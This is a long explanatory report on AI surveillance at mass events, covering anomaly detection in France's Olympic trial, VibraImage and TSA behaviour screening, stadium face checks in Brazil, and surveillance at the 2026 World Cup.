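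Even in a familiar scene, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the unusual frames would wrongly flag about 26,400 of 36,000 frames an hour. A working system would merge neighbouring flagged frames into one alert, but the alarm would still be on most of the time. Rashidi deliberately used a plain detector. Specialised detectors often score above 0.85 in their own scenes, but the test doesn't show how well they would work with a new camera.

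At an event, barriers, a stage and 50,000 people are all abnormal compared with last week's footage of an empty square. Anomalies also aren't necessarily dangerous. In the walkway footage, a bicycle counts as one.

Another possibility is to give short clips to a general AI model that handles both language and video, and ask whether anything is wrong. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall:

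F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best result was 0.64 on the campus footage, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 53%, and 0.48 on a second, more complex collection. The model found 4% of the unusual clips when asked only to look for unusual behaviour, and 53% when the question also named the kinds of event to look for, such as fighting. So even a method that needs no drawn zones works much better if somebody first writes a list of events.

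Newer and larger models may well do better. The Comité d'évaluation expected the next generation of products to use such models, and thought they would perform very well but be complicated to regulate.

### Why benchmark footage differs from an event

The older test collections are small. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) lists one with five minutes of video, another with 30 minutes, and a much larger one, UCF-Crime, with 128 hours. The paper also introduces its own collection of 234 hours. SNCF's 300 cameras in the trial produced 128 hours of video about every 26 minutes.

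Benchmarks also contain incidents far more often than real events do. In Rashidi's test footage, the share of frames showing something unusual ranged from 6% to 82%. On most cameras at a real event, that share is a tiny fraction of 1%, so precision would be far lower.

Many of the videos come from the internet, and *ESOM* (2026) notes that these often have watermarks and signs of editing. It also notes that most benchmarks use one fixed definition of an anomaly. Running is normal in a marathon but worrying at a station exit, so a fixed definition cannot suit every event. Researchers recorded the campus footage with surveillance cameras, which makes it more realistic, but conditions on a campus still differ from those at a stadium entrance in the rain.

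### An abandoned suitcase

Suppose a man puts down a suitcase in a station hall and walks off. The detector draws a box around the suitcase, and the tracker finds that the box isn't moving. If no person's box is close to it for a minute, the rule triggers an alert.

If the man has only stepped out of the camera's view and is standing next to his suitcase, the alert is wrong, even though the software has followed its rule correctly. The alert is also wrong if he is in full view but the detector misses him. The Comité d'évaluation found that the detector could miss an owner who was sitting down, wore clothes of a similar colour to the floor or wall, or had their legs hidden behind the luggage.

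Now suppose he really has left, and after 40 seconds a woman stops beside the suitcase to read the departure board. The software detects a person near the suitcase but cannot distinguish her from the owner, so it restarts the timer. In a busy station there may always be somebody within a metre or two, so an abandoned suitcase might never set off an alert. The method works best when the area around the suitcase is empty, which is rare at a large event.

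A tracker could in principle record that person 17 put the suitcase down, but it would lose him if the crowd hid him for too long. Software could also search for him by the colour of his clothes and his general shape. The European research programme Prevent developed this kind of search, and operators tried its products in the Lisbon, Genoa and Barcelona metros. RATP and SNCF cancelled their own tests because the French law did not provide for this kind of search, so the software's weakness with bags is partly due to a privacy safeguard.

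The detector also has to distinguish luggage from everything else that stays still. It flagged benches, signs, bins, buckets and cleaning machines. More seriously, it sometimes flagged people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. SNCF considered a correct alert worth checking if the object was opaque, such as a rucksack, or dangerous in itself, such as a gas cylinder, but not if it was a broom.

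### Calibration and the causes of error

Before each use, the operators and the supplier had to calibrate the software. For every camera they chose the events to detect, drew the zones and set the thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre. They then watched the results without acting on them and adjusted the settings.

The zones are fixed to the picture and not to the ground, so the camera must not move. If someone knocks it or turns it slightly, a zone drawn over the track may cover the platform instead. The operators therefore used fixed cameras, or movable ones they could lock in place, and had to redraw the zones whenever a camera moved.

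Perspective caused many of the early false alerts. In a camera's flat image, the head and chest of someone standing safely on the platform can cover part of the track, so the software reports a person on the track. Checking only the feet would help, but in a crowd other people often hide them. The operators drew narrower zones instead, but a zone that ignores everyone standing near the edge may also miss someone sitting on the edge with their legs over the track. SNCF had a similar problem with passengers getting on and off trains.

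A high camera is safer from theft and damage, but people look smaller and the steep angle hides their shape. The Paris police had trouble counting tightly packed people from high cameras. Cameras too close to the crowd also performed badly, because they did not show whole bodies. The software generally did better in metro and station corridors than in open spaces, probably because of where the cameras were.

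The operators had calibrated the software in fine weather, but heavy rain fell as the Olympics began. The software mistook puddles and reflections for objects on the ground, and the operators had to switch off some cameras for a time. At the Gare du Nord, staff had also added furniture after the calibration, and the software reported it as abandoned. Station furniture accounted for more than half of SNCF's false alerts for abandoned objects during the Games, and puddles, reflections and lighting for about a fifth.

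The system was supposed to work at night with infrared, but it was much less effective in the dark. At Vaires-sur-Marne, animals, insects and branches moving in the wind set off the intrusion alarm. Cameras connected over 4G sometimes delivered too few frames per second for the software to work properly.

Some events were hard for any camera to detect because harmless things look like them. The fire detectors reacted to car headlights, flashing beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset. Fall-detection software could not tell an accident from someone lying down on purpose, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person. The weapon detector in Cannes reacted to an outstretched arm and to a man scratching his nose, but missed some police pistols worn close to the body. It improved later in the year, when the town used lower cameras and better settings. It then detected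 soldiers' rifles, but also a toy gun from a funfair.

More time for calibration would have prevented some of these errors. SNCF initially spent almost two weeks on it before an event. Cannes had only four days before its film festival, partly because an interior ministry official had to be present. But calibration changed only the settings. The state had excluded software that continues to learn during use, so the underlying networks kept making the same mistakes until the supplier retrained them.

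### What a higher threshold hides

Operators who receive too many false alerts can raise the threshold. In a hypothetical festival, the crowd becomes dangerously dense ten times.

| Density threshold | Alerts | Correct alerts | Dangerous moments missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 9 | 1 | 20% | 90% |
| High | 4 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 40% |

With the higher threshold, the control room gets four alerts, all correct, and the system looks much better. But it misses six of the ten dangerous moments, and these do not appear in the log.

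The French operators made this choice repeatedly. SNCF received only five density alerts during the Olympics, all of them correct. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts at all during the Games. There may have been no surges, or the software may have failed to detect them.

Staff stop trusting a system that is usually wrong, and at the Cannes film festival the software produced more alarms than the police could check. Cannes later raised its thresholds, and the officers found the system far more usable. RATP set a minimum interval between repeated alerts from the same camera and zone. It kept the interval to 30 seconds to avoid missing a second incident.

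Operators can find out which events the software misses at a given threshold by staging those events. The Comité d'évaluation wanted staff to leave bags, walk into forbidden zones and simulate fires while the system was running. Abandoned bags and intrusions, at least, would be easy to stage, and operators could repeat the tests at several thresholds before choosing one.

### Whether body and movement data are biometric

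People disagree about whether the software complied with the French ban on biometric data. *Algorithmic detection of ‘abnormal events’ during the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games* (Bouadi and Lelieur, 2024) sets out the European definition, which covers physical or behavioural data that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. The technical question is therefore whether the numbers the software computes from a person's body could be used to pick out that person again.

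The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software used neither biometric data nor the colour of someone's clothes. The system deleted people's outlines as soon as it had checked them against the rule. An operator could still follow a flagged person from camera to camera, but had to do it by eye, as with any CCTV.

Piédallu and colleagues reply that the network learns on its own which features of a picture to use. Nothing stops it from relying on a person's gait, clothing or skin colour, and the developer might never know. In their view, the claim that the software processes no biometric data is technically false.

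Developers cannot directly see which features a network uses. But a network can respond to skin colour without being able to identify anyone. That would be a problem of discrimination, and testers could look for it by comparing error rates between groups. A person detector, unlike a face recognition network, learns to give everyone the same label, so details that distinguish one person from another are of little use for its task.

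The argument is stronger against trackers that store a description of person 17's appearance to find them again after someone has walked in front of them. A detailed enough description could also match them on another camera. Software that reduces people to moving stick figures avoids this, and Yao and colleagues describe it as more private. But it still records how a person walks, which can help to identify them.

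A laboratory could test this for any particular product by extracting the numbers the software computes for a few hundred volunteers and checking whether they match the same person on a different camera or day.

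## Attempts to detect emotion and hostile intent

Intent screening is supposed to pick out dangerous people before they have done anything, unlike the software in the French trial. The best-known example at a mass event is VibraImage, a Russian system that analyses tiny movements of the head. American airports tried a similar idea with trained officers, and government auditors examined that programme far more closely than anyone seems to have examined VibraImage.

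### How VibraImage scores a person

Viktor Minkin has developed VibraImage since about 2000 through his St Petersburg company, Elsys. Muscles and blood flow make everyone's head tremble slightly, and the trembling is partly related to the balance organs of the inner ear. Minkin argues that this trembling reveals a person's emotions, a link he calls the vestibulo-emotional reflex.

The Japanese company ELSYS Japan sells the system as Defender-X. The company explained how the software works in *ブラジル国画像解析を通じた都市犯罪防止に係る案件化調査* (2022), a report on a plan to sell it to Brazilian police. Japan's aid agency, JICA, published the report but does not vouch for its contents.

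A camera films a person for a few seconds. For each pixel, the software measures how many times per second the picture changes and how much the brightness varies, and uses this to calculate how strongly the head is vibrating. It converts the result into scores for states such as aggression, stress and tension. If the moving area and the amount of change exceed a set threshold, the frame around the person's face turns red, the computer saves a picture, and a recorded voice alerts the staff.

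In *Suspect AI* (2020), James Wright, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, describes being tested at the company's Tokyo office. He scored 52.4 for aggression, just above the normal range of 20 to 50. A director told him that he was "a very aggressive person, potentially", and probably didn't know it. The system also gave him a score for charm. Its suspiciousness score combines aggression, tension and stress.

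The technical requirements are hard to meet in a crowd. According to ELSYS Japan, the camera must be almost perfectly still, and the light on the person's face should vary by less than one lux per second, a very small change. The person must stay in view for two to five seconds and appear fairly large in the picture, and nobody else can walk in front of them. Yet ELSYS Japan also says that one camera can analyse 10 to 15 people at once. A queue at a checkpoint might meet these conditions, but a crowd walking towards a floodlit stadium would not.

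### The events where it was reportedly used

The best evidence comes from the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. The New York Times' *Heightened security, visible and invisible, blankets the Sochi Olympics* reported from the city that VibraImage was scanning passengers before they boarded trains to the Olympic sites, and that many of them did not realise it. Popular Science's *Inside Russia’s Ridiculous Sochi Security Scanner* called the system "an expensive scam" at best, but relied on the Times report as evidence that it was in use.

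It is unclear how well VibraImage worked, because the only figures appear to come from the companies that sell it. JETRO's *ロシア・スタートアップ事例集* (2019), a collection of company profiles by Japan's trade promotion agency, says that 1,000 inspectors used VibraImage at every Sochi checkpoint and assessed three million people in a month. It gives an accuracy of 95% without citing a source or defining accuracy. If this meant that the system wrongly flagged 5% of visitors, it would have produced about 5,000 false alerts on an average day.

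ELSYS Japan reports only 2,410 alerts from 262 gates on one day of the Games. It says that 72% of the people flagged were carrying prohibited items such as drugs, alcohol or explosives, 20% had no valid ticket, and the other 8% fell into an unexplained category. The head movements may not have led staff to the prohibited items, because the rail passengers also went through metal detectors and bag X-rays, which could have found some of them. The company also doesn't say how many unflagged visitors had alcohol in their bags, so there is nothing to compare the 72% with. Biometric Update's *Shake your head all you want* notes that it is unclear whether inspectors used the system to pull people aside.

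The evidence for other events is thinner. Wright reports that the Japanese security company ALSOK used the software at the 2016 G7 summit, but his source is an interview with managers at ELSYS Japan. For the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang and the 2018 World Cup in Russia, he cites an October 2019 article by JETRO. JETRO's profile of Elsys, published the following month, mentions only Sochi. The sales managers also expected the Tokyo Olympics to use the system.

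It is unclear whether any event used intent screening in 2025 or 2026. Outsiders could easily miss such screening. ELSYS Japan says its software runs on an ordinary computer and network camera, and that large Japanese electronics companies build it into their own security products.

### What VibraImage measures

Wright searched Google Scholar in January 2020 and found 287 results that mentioned VibraImage. People with a commercial interest in the system had written a large proportion of them, and 41 came from two conferences that Elsys organised. Many of the papers assumed that the system worked. When Minkin assessed its accuracy in 2019, he compared different versions of his own software. That can show whether the versions agree, but not whether a person with a high aggression score is aggressive.

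Japanese researchers with no apparent link to the company ran a more useful test in 2018. They compared VibraImage scores with the results of established psychological questionnaires and found almost no statistically significant correlations. They concluded that they did not know what the system was measuring, so they could not rule out that it might detect a suspicious person. People can misjudge or hide their feelings when they answer questionnaires, but a score that measured stress should still show at least some relationship with their answers.

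The system's origin is just as obscure. A manager told Wright that its algorithms were based on Soviet experiments on about 100,000 people, some of whom were exposed to cold to see how they trembled. Minkin's publications on VibraImage do not mention this data. Wright points out that if the data exists, Elsys may have built a product on unethical experiments, and that if it doesn't, it is odd that the company considers the story good publicity.

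Wright also argues that this opacity makes the system more powerful. It produces precise numbers about people's feelings, and because nobody can check those numbers, the operator can decide what they mean and the person being assessed cannot prove them wrong. Publishing the code would not solve this, because the code would not explain why a certain vibration should mean aggression.

The company also cites evidence from real attacks. According to JICA's summary of the Brazilian project, the software identified the Boston Marathon bombers and the man who shot a Russian ambassador, but only after the attacks. The test means little without the number of bystanders the software flagged, because a system that flagged half the Boston crowd could well have flagged the bombers too.

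ELSYS Japan warns that a flagged person is not necessarily a suspect, and acknowledges that the software also picks out people who feel unwell or have a physical disability. At a large event, these people will far outnumber attackers.

Minkin denies that VibraImage is artificial intelligence. The denial is commercially useful because rules on emotion recognition, such as the European Union's, apply to AI systems. ELSYS Japan told JICA that Defender-X raised no regulatory problem because it did not use AI. The company also said it planned to expand abroad quickly, before countries introduced regulations.

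### Behaviour detection officers at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. By 2012 SPOT had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, but it was not designed for sports or other mass events.

Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and briefly talking to passengers. They learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and related behaviour, and gave points for the ones they saw. A passenger with enough points was searched while the officers made conversation and looked for further signs, which took 13 minutes on average. If the score rose past a higher threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

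*Aviation Security* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the most thorough review of the programme. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies of deception from the previous 60 years. Observers who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one meta-analysis, people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others. In another, people moved their hands, feet and legs less when they lied, contrary to the common belief that liars fidget.

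The officers also applied the signs inconsistently. Some referred nobody for a search, while others referred up to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently. Five said they had seen passengers at their airport selected for their race, national origin or appearance, while 20 said they had not. In a small study of a similar programme in another country, passengers selected for their behaviour seemed more likely to need further questioning than passengers chosen at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with people who looked similar.

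Over two years at 49 airports, TSA officers sent about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or about 0.6% of those screened. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, drugs and forged documents, but there was no category for terrorism. The TSA said it rarely learned whether a case was later connected with terrorism. It had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

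### The government's defence of SPOT

GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence that the method worked. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, refused, relying partly on a study it had commissioned in 2007 and published in 2011. The study found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured.

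The comparison between SPOT and random selection was unfair. The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and might have searched them less carefully. At one airport, they made up the "random" numbers by calling them out. The scoring system also favoured SPOT. Passengers selected for their behaviour already had many points when the search began, while those selected at random had few or none, so they were less likely to reach the threshold for calling the police. Only the police could make arrests, so this scoring made SPOT look better at producing them.

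GAO reanalysed the 41 behavioural signs in the study and found that 18 were more common among passengers with at least one high-risk outcome, such as carrying a forged document, while 20 were more common among passengers with none. The department objected that GAO had used different statistical methods. GAO replied that it had first repeated the original analysis and then extended it to the full data. GAO also considered the underlying data too unreliable to show whether the signs worked.

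DHS also argued that much of the research on lying had little to do with airports. That is a fair objection to experiments in which students tell harmless lies, but GAO's evidence included higher-stakes situations, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The department added that SPOT was meant to pick out people showing fear or stress for a closer check, not to identify liars or terrorists. However, the TSA stated in its own strategy that the purpose was to find people who intended harm. The more modest aim also makes the programme harder to justify, because many innocent people are stressed at an airport.

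### Replacing the officers with sensors

Soon after SPOT's officers began work, DHS wanted to automate the task. Jay Cohen, its head of science and technology, proposed using video cameras and computers to analyse passengers' heart rate, breathing, body temperature, spoken answers and fleeting facial expressions, according to Scientific American's *Airport security now reads minds*. The department pursued this idea in a research project called Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST).

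A sensor can measure a pulse more accurately than an officer can judge nervousness by eye, and it doesn't get tired, but the reading does not explain why the pulse is fast. The passenger may have run to the gate or be afraid of flying. A 2008 study for the Defense Department, cited by GAO, found no scientific evidence that signs of fear or nervousness could be used to infer what someone was going to do. GAO nevertheless accepted that automated methods might one day combine several signals usefully, and it also saw promise in interviews with unexpected questions.

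### Why expressions are poor evidence of feelings

The idea that faces reveal emotions owes much to the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who also advised on SPOT. From the 1960s, he showed photographs of expressions to people in different cultures, who largely agreed on which showed emotions such as anger and fear. He concluded that a few basic emotions have universal expressions, and argued that the face can also reveal feelings a person is trying to hide.

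Viewers can agree on which emotion a photographed face shows even if people who feel that emotion don't usually make that face. Wright quotes three objections that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues raised in a 2019 review of the evidence. People do not reliably express the same emotion with the same facial movements, the same movements can accompany different emotions, and researchers have not adequately accounted for culture and context.

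Software could record a person's face perfectly and still be wrong about what the person feels. A football supporter may scowl because he is angry, because the sun is in his eyes or because his team is losing, and another may keep a straight face while furious.

VibraImage analyses head movements rather than expressions, so the review does not directly refute it. But it also depends on a reliable link between movement and emotion, which its developers have not shown to exist. Even a perfect emotion detector could not reliably identify hostile intent, because a determined attacker may be calm and a harmless person who fears crowds may be terrified.

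### One attacker among 80,000 spectators

A separate statistical problem would remain even if the science were much better. Suppose one of the 80,000 spectators at a stadium plans an attack, and a detector is right 90% of the time for both attackers and innocent people. It has a 90% chance of flagging the attacker, but it also flags 10% of everyone else, or about 8,000 people.

The precision formula used earlier for faces gives about one correct alert in 8,900. At nearly every match there is no attacker, so all 8,000 alerts would be false. If each check took 13 minutes, as at the airports, checking them all would take more than 1,700 hours. The stadium would need almost 600 teams working at once to finish within three hours.

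Alerts could help by showing staff where to look more closely, provided a second check were quick and reliable. In this example, a flagged person is about nine times as likely to be the attacker as a spectator chosen at random. But many stadiums already search everyone at the entrance, and a second search cannot show what someone intends to do. The detector would have to clear 99.99% of innocent people to reduce the false alerts to about eight.

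The assumed 90% is also generous, given that human observers are right 54% of the time when they try to detect lies. The true figure for attackers would be very hard to establish because there are too few of them to test. Researchers can ask volunteers to carry a fake bomb, but the volunteers know that nobody will get hurt, so they may not behave as real attackers do.

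## Face checks at stadium gates and the 2026 World Cup

Stadium operators increasingly use face verification at the gate to check that the person entering is the ticket holder. To do this, they must first collect a name and a good photograph from everyone who attends, and the police can then search that collection for people they are looking for.

### How entry by face works

Before the match, fans register through an app or website. They usually photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software compares the two to confirm that the document is theirs. The software then turns the selfie into a template and links it to the fan's ticket. Some American baseball grounds already admit people by face. Privacy International explains that fans using Major League Baseball's Go-Ahead Entry submit a picture in advance and walk in without presenting a ticket.

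At the gate, a camera takes a new picture and the software makes a template from it. If the fan also scans a ticket, the software compares the new template with the one stored for that ticket, which is face verification in the strict sense. If the fan doesn't scan a ticket, the software has to compare the new template with those of everyone who has a ticket to the match.

Searching for a face among all ticket holders makes a false match more likely than checking it against one photo. In the National Physical Laboratory's street test, the software made about one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, someone without a ticket would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of matching one of 40,000 ticket holders. That is still accurate enough for a ticket check, and a gate camera gets a much clearer picture than one in a busy street. The more common problem is probably that the software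 fails to recognise genuine ticket holders. If this happened to 1% of a crowd of 40,000, staff would have to check 400 people by hand.

### From a ticket check to a police search

The operator can pass the face pictures taken at the gate to the police, who compare them with their own list of wanted people. Fans notice no difference, but a mistake then has worse consequences, because a false match brings the police, whereas a failed ticket check only sends the fan to a member of staff.

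Searching for wanted people also takes far more comparisons. Checking 40,000 fans against their own pictures takes 40,000, while checking them against 100,000 pictures of wanted people takes four billion. At the same error rate, that would produce about 67 false alerts. The police can reduce this number by raising the threshold, and the selfies' good quality should help.

Registration also gives the police more time, since they can start searching as soon as fans enrol. Fans supply their names and document numbers, so the police can look for outstanding warrants without comparing faces. This avoids confusing people who look alike, although a warrant can still be out of date.

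### Brazil's stadium law

Article 148 of Brazil's General Sports Law of June 2023 requires venues that hold more than 20,000 people to have cameras at the turnstiles, identify spectators biometrically and run a control centre that can monitor the crowd. Clubs had two years to comply, until 14 June 2025, according to Sumsub's *Facial Biometrics Made Obligatory for Entry to Major Stadiums Across Brazil* (2025).

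Article 158 of *Lei 14597* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023) makes biometric registration a condition of entry for everyone over 16. Venues must turn away or remove anyone who has not registered.

Fingerprints would also satisfy the law, according to AFP's *To beat football violence, Brazilian clubs scan every fan*, but most large clubs chose facial recognition. By March 2025, 15 of the 20 top-division clubs had together spent more than 100 million reais on the technology, at 4 to 9 million per stadium, according to Correio Braziliense's *O VAR do acesso ao estádio* (2025).

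The main justification for face checks is violence between supporters. AFP gives the example of a young woman who died when glass from a thrown bottle cut her throat during a fight. Biometric gates can keep out banned fans and help the police work out afterwards who was present, but they can do little about fights in the surrounding streets.

Palmeiras, a São Paulo club, installed its gates in 2023, well before the deadline. Their stated purpose was to confirm that the person entering had bought the ticket. But the club also joined a state security programme called Muralha Paulista, and Reuters' *Soccer-Palmeiras' facial recognition on match tickets helps police arrest criminals* (2023) reported that police used the system to arrest 28 people over four matches. The system also identified 253 missing people, according to a fuller version of the Reuters story. Most of them had probably returned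 home long before without anyone updating the police record, since so many people who were still missing are unlikely to have attended four matches.

If each match drew about 40,000 fans, the police made one arrest per 5,700 people. At Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, the London police made one arrest per 2,300 faces scanned. The two populations are very different, and a wanted person has a reason to avoid a stadium that requires registration.

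Muralha Paulista now connects almost 100,000 cameras, including number-plate readers, and compares faces with the national database of arrest warrants, according to Correio da Manhã (2026). It has also spread beyond football to the São Paulo Formula 1 Grand Prix, where police arrested ten wanted people after the organiser agreed to share data with the state, according to Rápido no Ar's *Muralha Paulista*.

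The federal government wants to do the same elsewhere. Brasil de Fato reports that the justice ministry and the Brazilian football confederation began a programme in September 2023 to use stadium biometrics for public security as well as ticket checks. The ministry's public security department, Senasp, was still expanding its stadium project in February 2026 (Senasp, 2026).

The arrest totals don't show how many fans the police stopped by mistake. According to The Brasilians (2026), researchers at CESeC, a Brazilian public security research centre, found 24 apparent facial recognition failures that occurred between 2019 and April 2025. The wrongful stop at the Sergipe state final is the best known. The list covers all uses of the technology, so it gives no error rate for stadiums, and it probably leaves out many people who never complained publicly.

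Data Privacy Brasil (2023), a digital rights group, argued that two of the bill's articles, including 148, were unconstitutional and incompatible with data protection. In practice, clubs also collect more data than the law requires. Goiás has small turnstiles for children, and 30,000 of its 210,000 registered fans are between two and 14 years old, according to Brasil de Fato. The law doesn't require any of these children to register. A club that wants to know which adult a child came with could record that on the adult's ticket. Five other big clubs did not answer when researchers asked how many children they had enrolled.

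### Fan identity cards in Russia and Qatar

Two World Cup hosts tied tickets to identities without relying on face matching at the gate. For the 2018 tournament, Russia required every spectator to have a Fan ID as well as a ticket. Fans gave their personal details and a photograph, and received a card showing their name and picture. Foreign fans could use it to enter Russia without a visa and travel free on special trains between host cities.

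Qatar's Hayya card worked in much the same way in 2022. Foreign visitors applied online with their passport details and a photograph, and during the tournament they needed an approved card to enter both the country and the stadiums. The card also gave them free public transport.

The card did bring these benefits, and a steward could check it by eye. But nobody could attend without one, so the state could exclude a fan by rejecting the application. The state also acquired a good photograph of each applicant linked to a name and a ticket, which is much the same material that the operator of a face gate acquires. It could search those photographs by face even if the stadium had no suitable cameras.

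### What FIFA used in 2026

FIFA's instructions for the 2026 World Cup required spectators to present a ticket in a mobile app to enter a stadium. Someone whose phone didn't work could enter with the friend who held both tickets, which suggests that entry did not depend on an identity check. Before the tournament, many websites had predicted a single biometric pass for fans in all three host countries, but FIFA's published rules don't support this.

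FIFA's stadium code (2026) allowed entry only with a ticket, an accreditation or another access device that FIFA had approved in writing. The code took precedence over each stadium's own rules, so a venue that normally admitted fans by face needed FIFA's written approval to continue. There is no published approval for any venue. The code also let organisers use "technical aids" to decide whether someone was a security risk. That wording is broad enough to cover comparing faces with a watch-list, but it is not evidence that organisers did so.

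The best-documented use of facial recognition at the tournament was in hotels. FIFA's *Privacy Notice*, which took effect on 10 July, nine days before the final, described cameras at the entrances to "FIFA Clubs" in hotels for VIP guests. The software compared each arrival with the photographs that guests had supplied when they registered. If it found no match, it treated the person as unknown instead of turning them away automatically, and staff could check their identity by hand.

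FIFA said it deleted the new pictures and templates after matching, and that temporary data stayed in the system for no more than a day. It kept the registration photographs until 31 July, or longer if it needed them for purposes such as an investigation or legal claim. It did not use the data to train facial recognition models, but it could disclose data to the police and other authorities.

### What host cities and stadiums used

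Ranking Digital Rights compiled the most complete list of suppliers. In *The Silent World Cup Winners are the Companies Normalizing Surveillance*, its staff members dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri (2026) reported that at least 15 companies had signed new agreements with host cities or renewed old ones. A larger count of 21 includes companies such as Clearview AI, whose face search service police in host cities already used. They found no Clearview contract specifically for the World Cup.

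| Place | Equipment or contract | Facial recognition during the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | NWN system for credentials and access control, with plans for fans | Reported, but unconfirmed for fans |
| Atlanta | Wicket system for entry by face, on trial from 2022 and expanded in 2024 | Reported, but unconfirmed |
| Kansas City | SafeSpace Global cameras for up to 30 buses | Planned, but delayed |
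| State of Mexico | 5,000 new cameras with biometric identification | Capability reported, but no results published |
| Dallas | Axon police contract extended for $120 million, and more police cameras | No evidence of crowd searches |
| Houston | Derq traffic cameras for $350,000 | None, according to the supplier |
| Seattle | Expanded CCTV | No evidence of crowd searches |
| Vancouver | Telus CCTV contract for up to 12 million Canadian dollars | No evidence of crowd searches |

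Boston's matches took place at Gillette Stadium in Foxborough. In April 2025, the stadium's owner announced a five-year partnership with NWN, whose facial recognition system already handled credentials and access control, according to Biometric Update's *Gillette Stadium looks to facial recognition for ticketing, payments, more*. WHDH's *Gillette Stadium to receive AI upgrade aiming to enhance fan experience* reported that the owner aimed to offer the system to fans in the 2026 season, but that the changes could take up to five years.

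By June 2026, some coverage was reporting the plan as fact. The Next Web's *Your face is the ticket* stated that fans at Gillette could link their face to a digital wallet, then enter and pay without a ticket or card. That may have been true of ordinary matches, but FIFA began taking over the stadium in mid-May, as Axios' *No ticket?* (2026) reported, and its own entry rules then applied. Those rules didn't cover payment, so fans could conceivably have bought food using facial recognition, but nobody seems to have published evidence that they did.

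Dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri name Boston and Atlanta as two venues that used facial recognition at the World Cup. Ranking Digital Rights cites sources for this from April 2025 and September 2024. These are good evidence that the stadiums had the equipment, but they are too early to show that it was running during matches in 2026.

Boston bans its city government from using facial recognition, but the ban does not cover a privately owned stadium in another town.

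The Austrian company Axess equipped the World Cup stadiums in Boston, Miami, Philadelphia, Seattle and Vancouver with electronic gates, including 148 at Gillette Stadium, the Boston venue. After the tournament, Axess (2026) reported about two million entries at 33 matches. Electronic gates can work without recognising faces, so these figures don't show that anyone entered by face recognition.

Kansas City's transport authority first intended to put up to five facial recognition cameras in each of nine buses, and by June 2026 it was discussing as many as 30 buses. According to dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri, the authority delayed the cameras during the World Cup but still planned to install them.

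The State of Mexico, which surrounds much of Mexico City, comes closest to searching crowds. Ranking Digital Rights reports that the state's cameras could identify people biometrically, track them and check them against databases. The organisation gives no figures for faces scanned, alerts or arrests, so it is impossible to tell how much the authorities used these functions on World Cup visitors.

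The evidence for some entries on lists of World Cup surveillance is weaker than it looks. Dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri write that the company KeepZone AI provided a threat detection system to Mexican authorities. The agreement, as Ranking Digital Rights quotes it, made KeepZone a reseller of another firm's product and described the World Cup as an "identified program opportunity", meaning a hoped-for sale. Their article also originally listed the Houston traffic cameras, but they removed the reference after the supplier objected that its product recognised neither faces nor number plates.

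Other equipment monitored crowds without necessarily identifying anyone. FIFA's technology partner, Lenovo, made digital models of all 16 stadiums that analysed crowd patterns. Robot dogs with cameras patrolled the broadcast centre in Dallas and the stadium in New Jersey. Seattle's mayor switched on and expanded a camera network that the city had shut down over concerns about biometric privacy, according to The Latino Newsletter.

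Ranking Digital Rights concludes that fans could not attend without being "biometrically identified", but its evidence doesn't support this for all 16 stadiums. The criticism that outsiders have to guess which stadiums do this is fair, however. The American host cities received $625 million in federal security grants, plus $221 million for counter-drone equipment, and only Atlanta, Boston and Dallas published any of their intended uses for the money.

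### Immigration authorities and event data

In the United States, the greatest fear was that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) would use the tournament to find people to deport. The Latino Newsletter reports that more than 120 groups, including the ACLU and Amnesty International, issued a travel advisory warning visitors of social media screening, phone searches, racial profiling, arrest, detention, deportation and even death. These warnings concerned immigration enforcement generally, and only part of the risk involved cameras.

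Event data could plausibly have reached ICE through local police. Police in Dallas, Houston and Miami had signed agreements to work with the agency, according to Amnesty International's *FIFA and World Cup hosts must prevent tournament becoming a threat*. Dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri report that police in Atlanta had already used number-plate readers to run immigration searches for ICE. This is evidence that a system bought for ordinary policing can serve immigration enforcement, though the searches used number plates rather than faces and were not connected with the World Cup.

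The American government already has photographs of foreign fans who applied for a visa, so stadium face data could add little except where they were and when. But an undocumented resident may not be in any federal photograph database. If that person enrolled a selfie and an identity document to enter a stadium, the record could be new to the authorities.

In March 2026 Amnesty complained that neither FIFA nor the American authorities had given any guarantee against racial profiling, indiscriminate raids or unlawful deportation. FIFA had required each host city to write a human rights plan and suggested in its guidance that the plans cover surveillance and personal data. Only four of the 16 cities had published a plan by the beginning of April, and none of those plans mentioned protection from abusive immigration enforcement. Monterrey eventually published its plan as an Instagram story.

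Ranking Digital Rights found that only Boston, Toronto and Vancouver dealt explicitly with privacy. In the summary of its plan, Atlanta promised a review of facial recognition and a public report on surveillance, but neither promise appeared in the full plan.

FIFA's privacy notice for the hotel clubs didn't rule out sharing data with ICE either, because it allowed disclosure in response to lawful requests from "competent authorities". Quick deletion offered better protection than the notice, since FIFA couldn't hand over deleted face templates.

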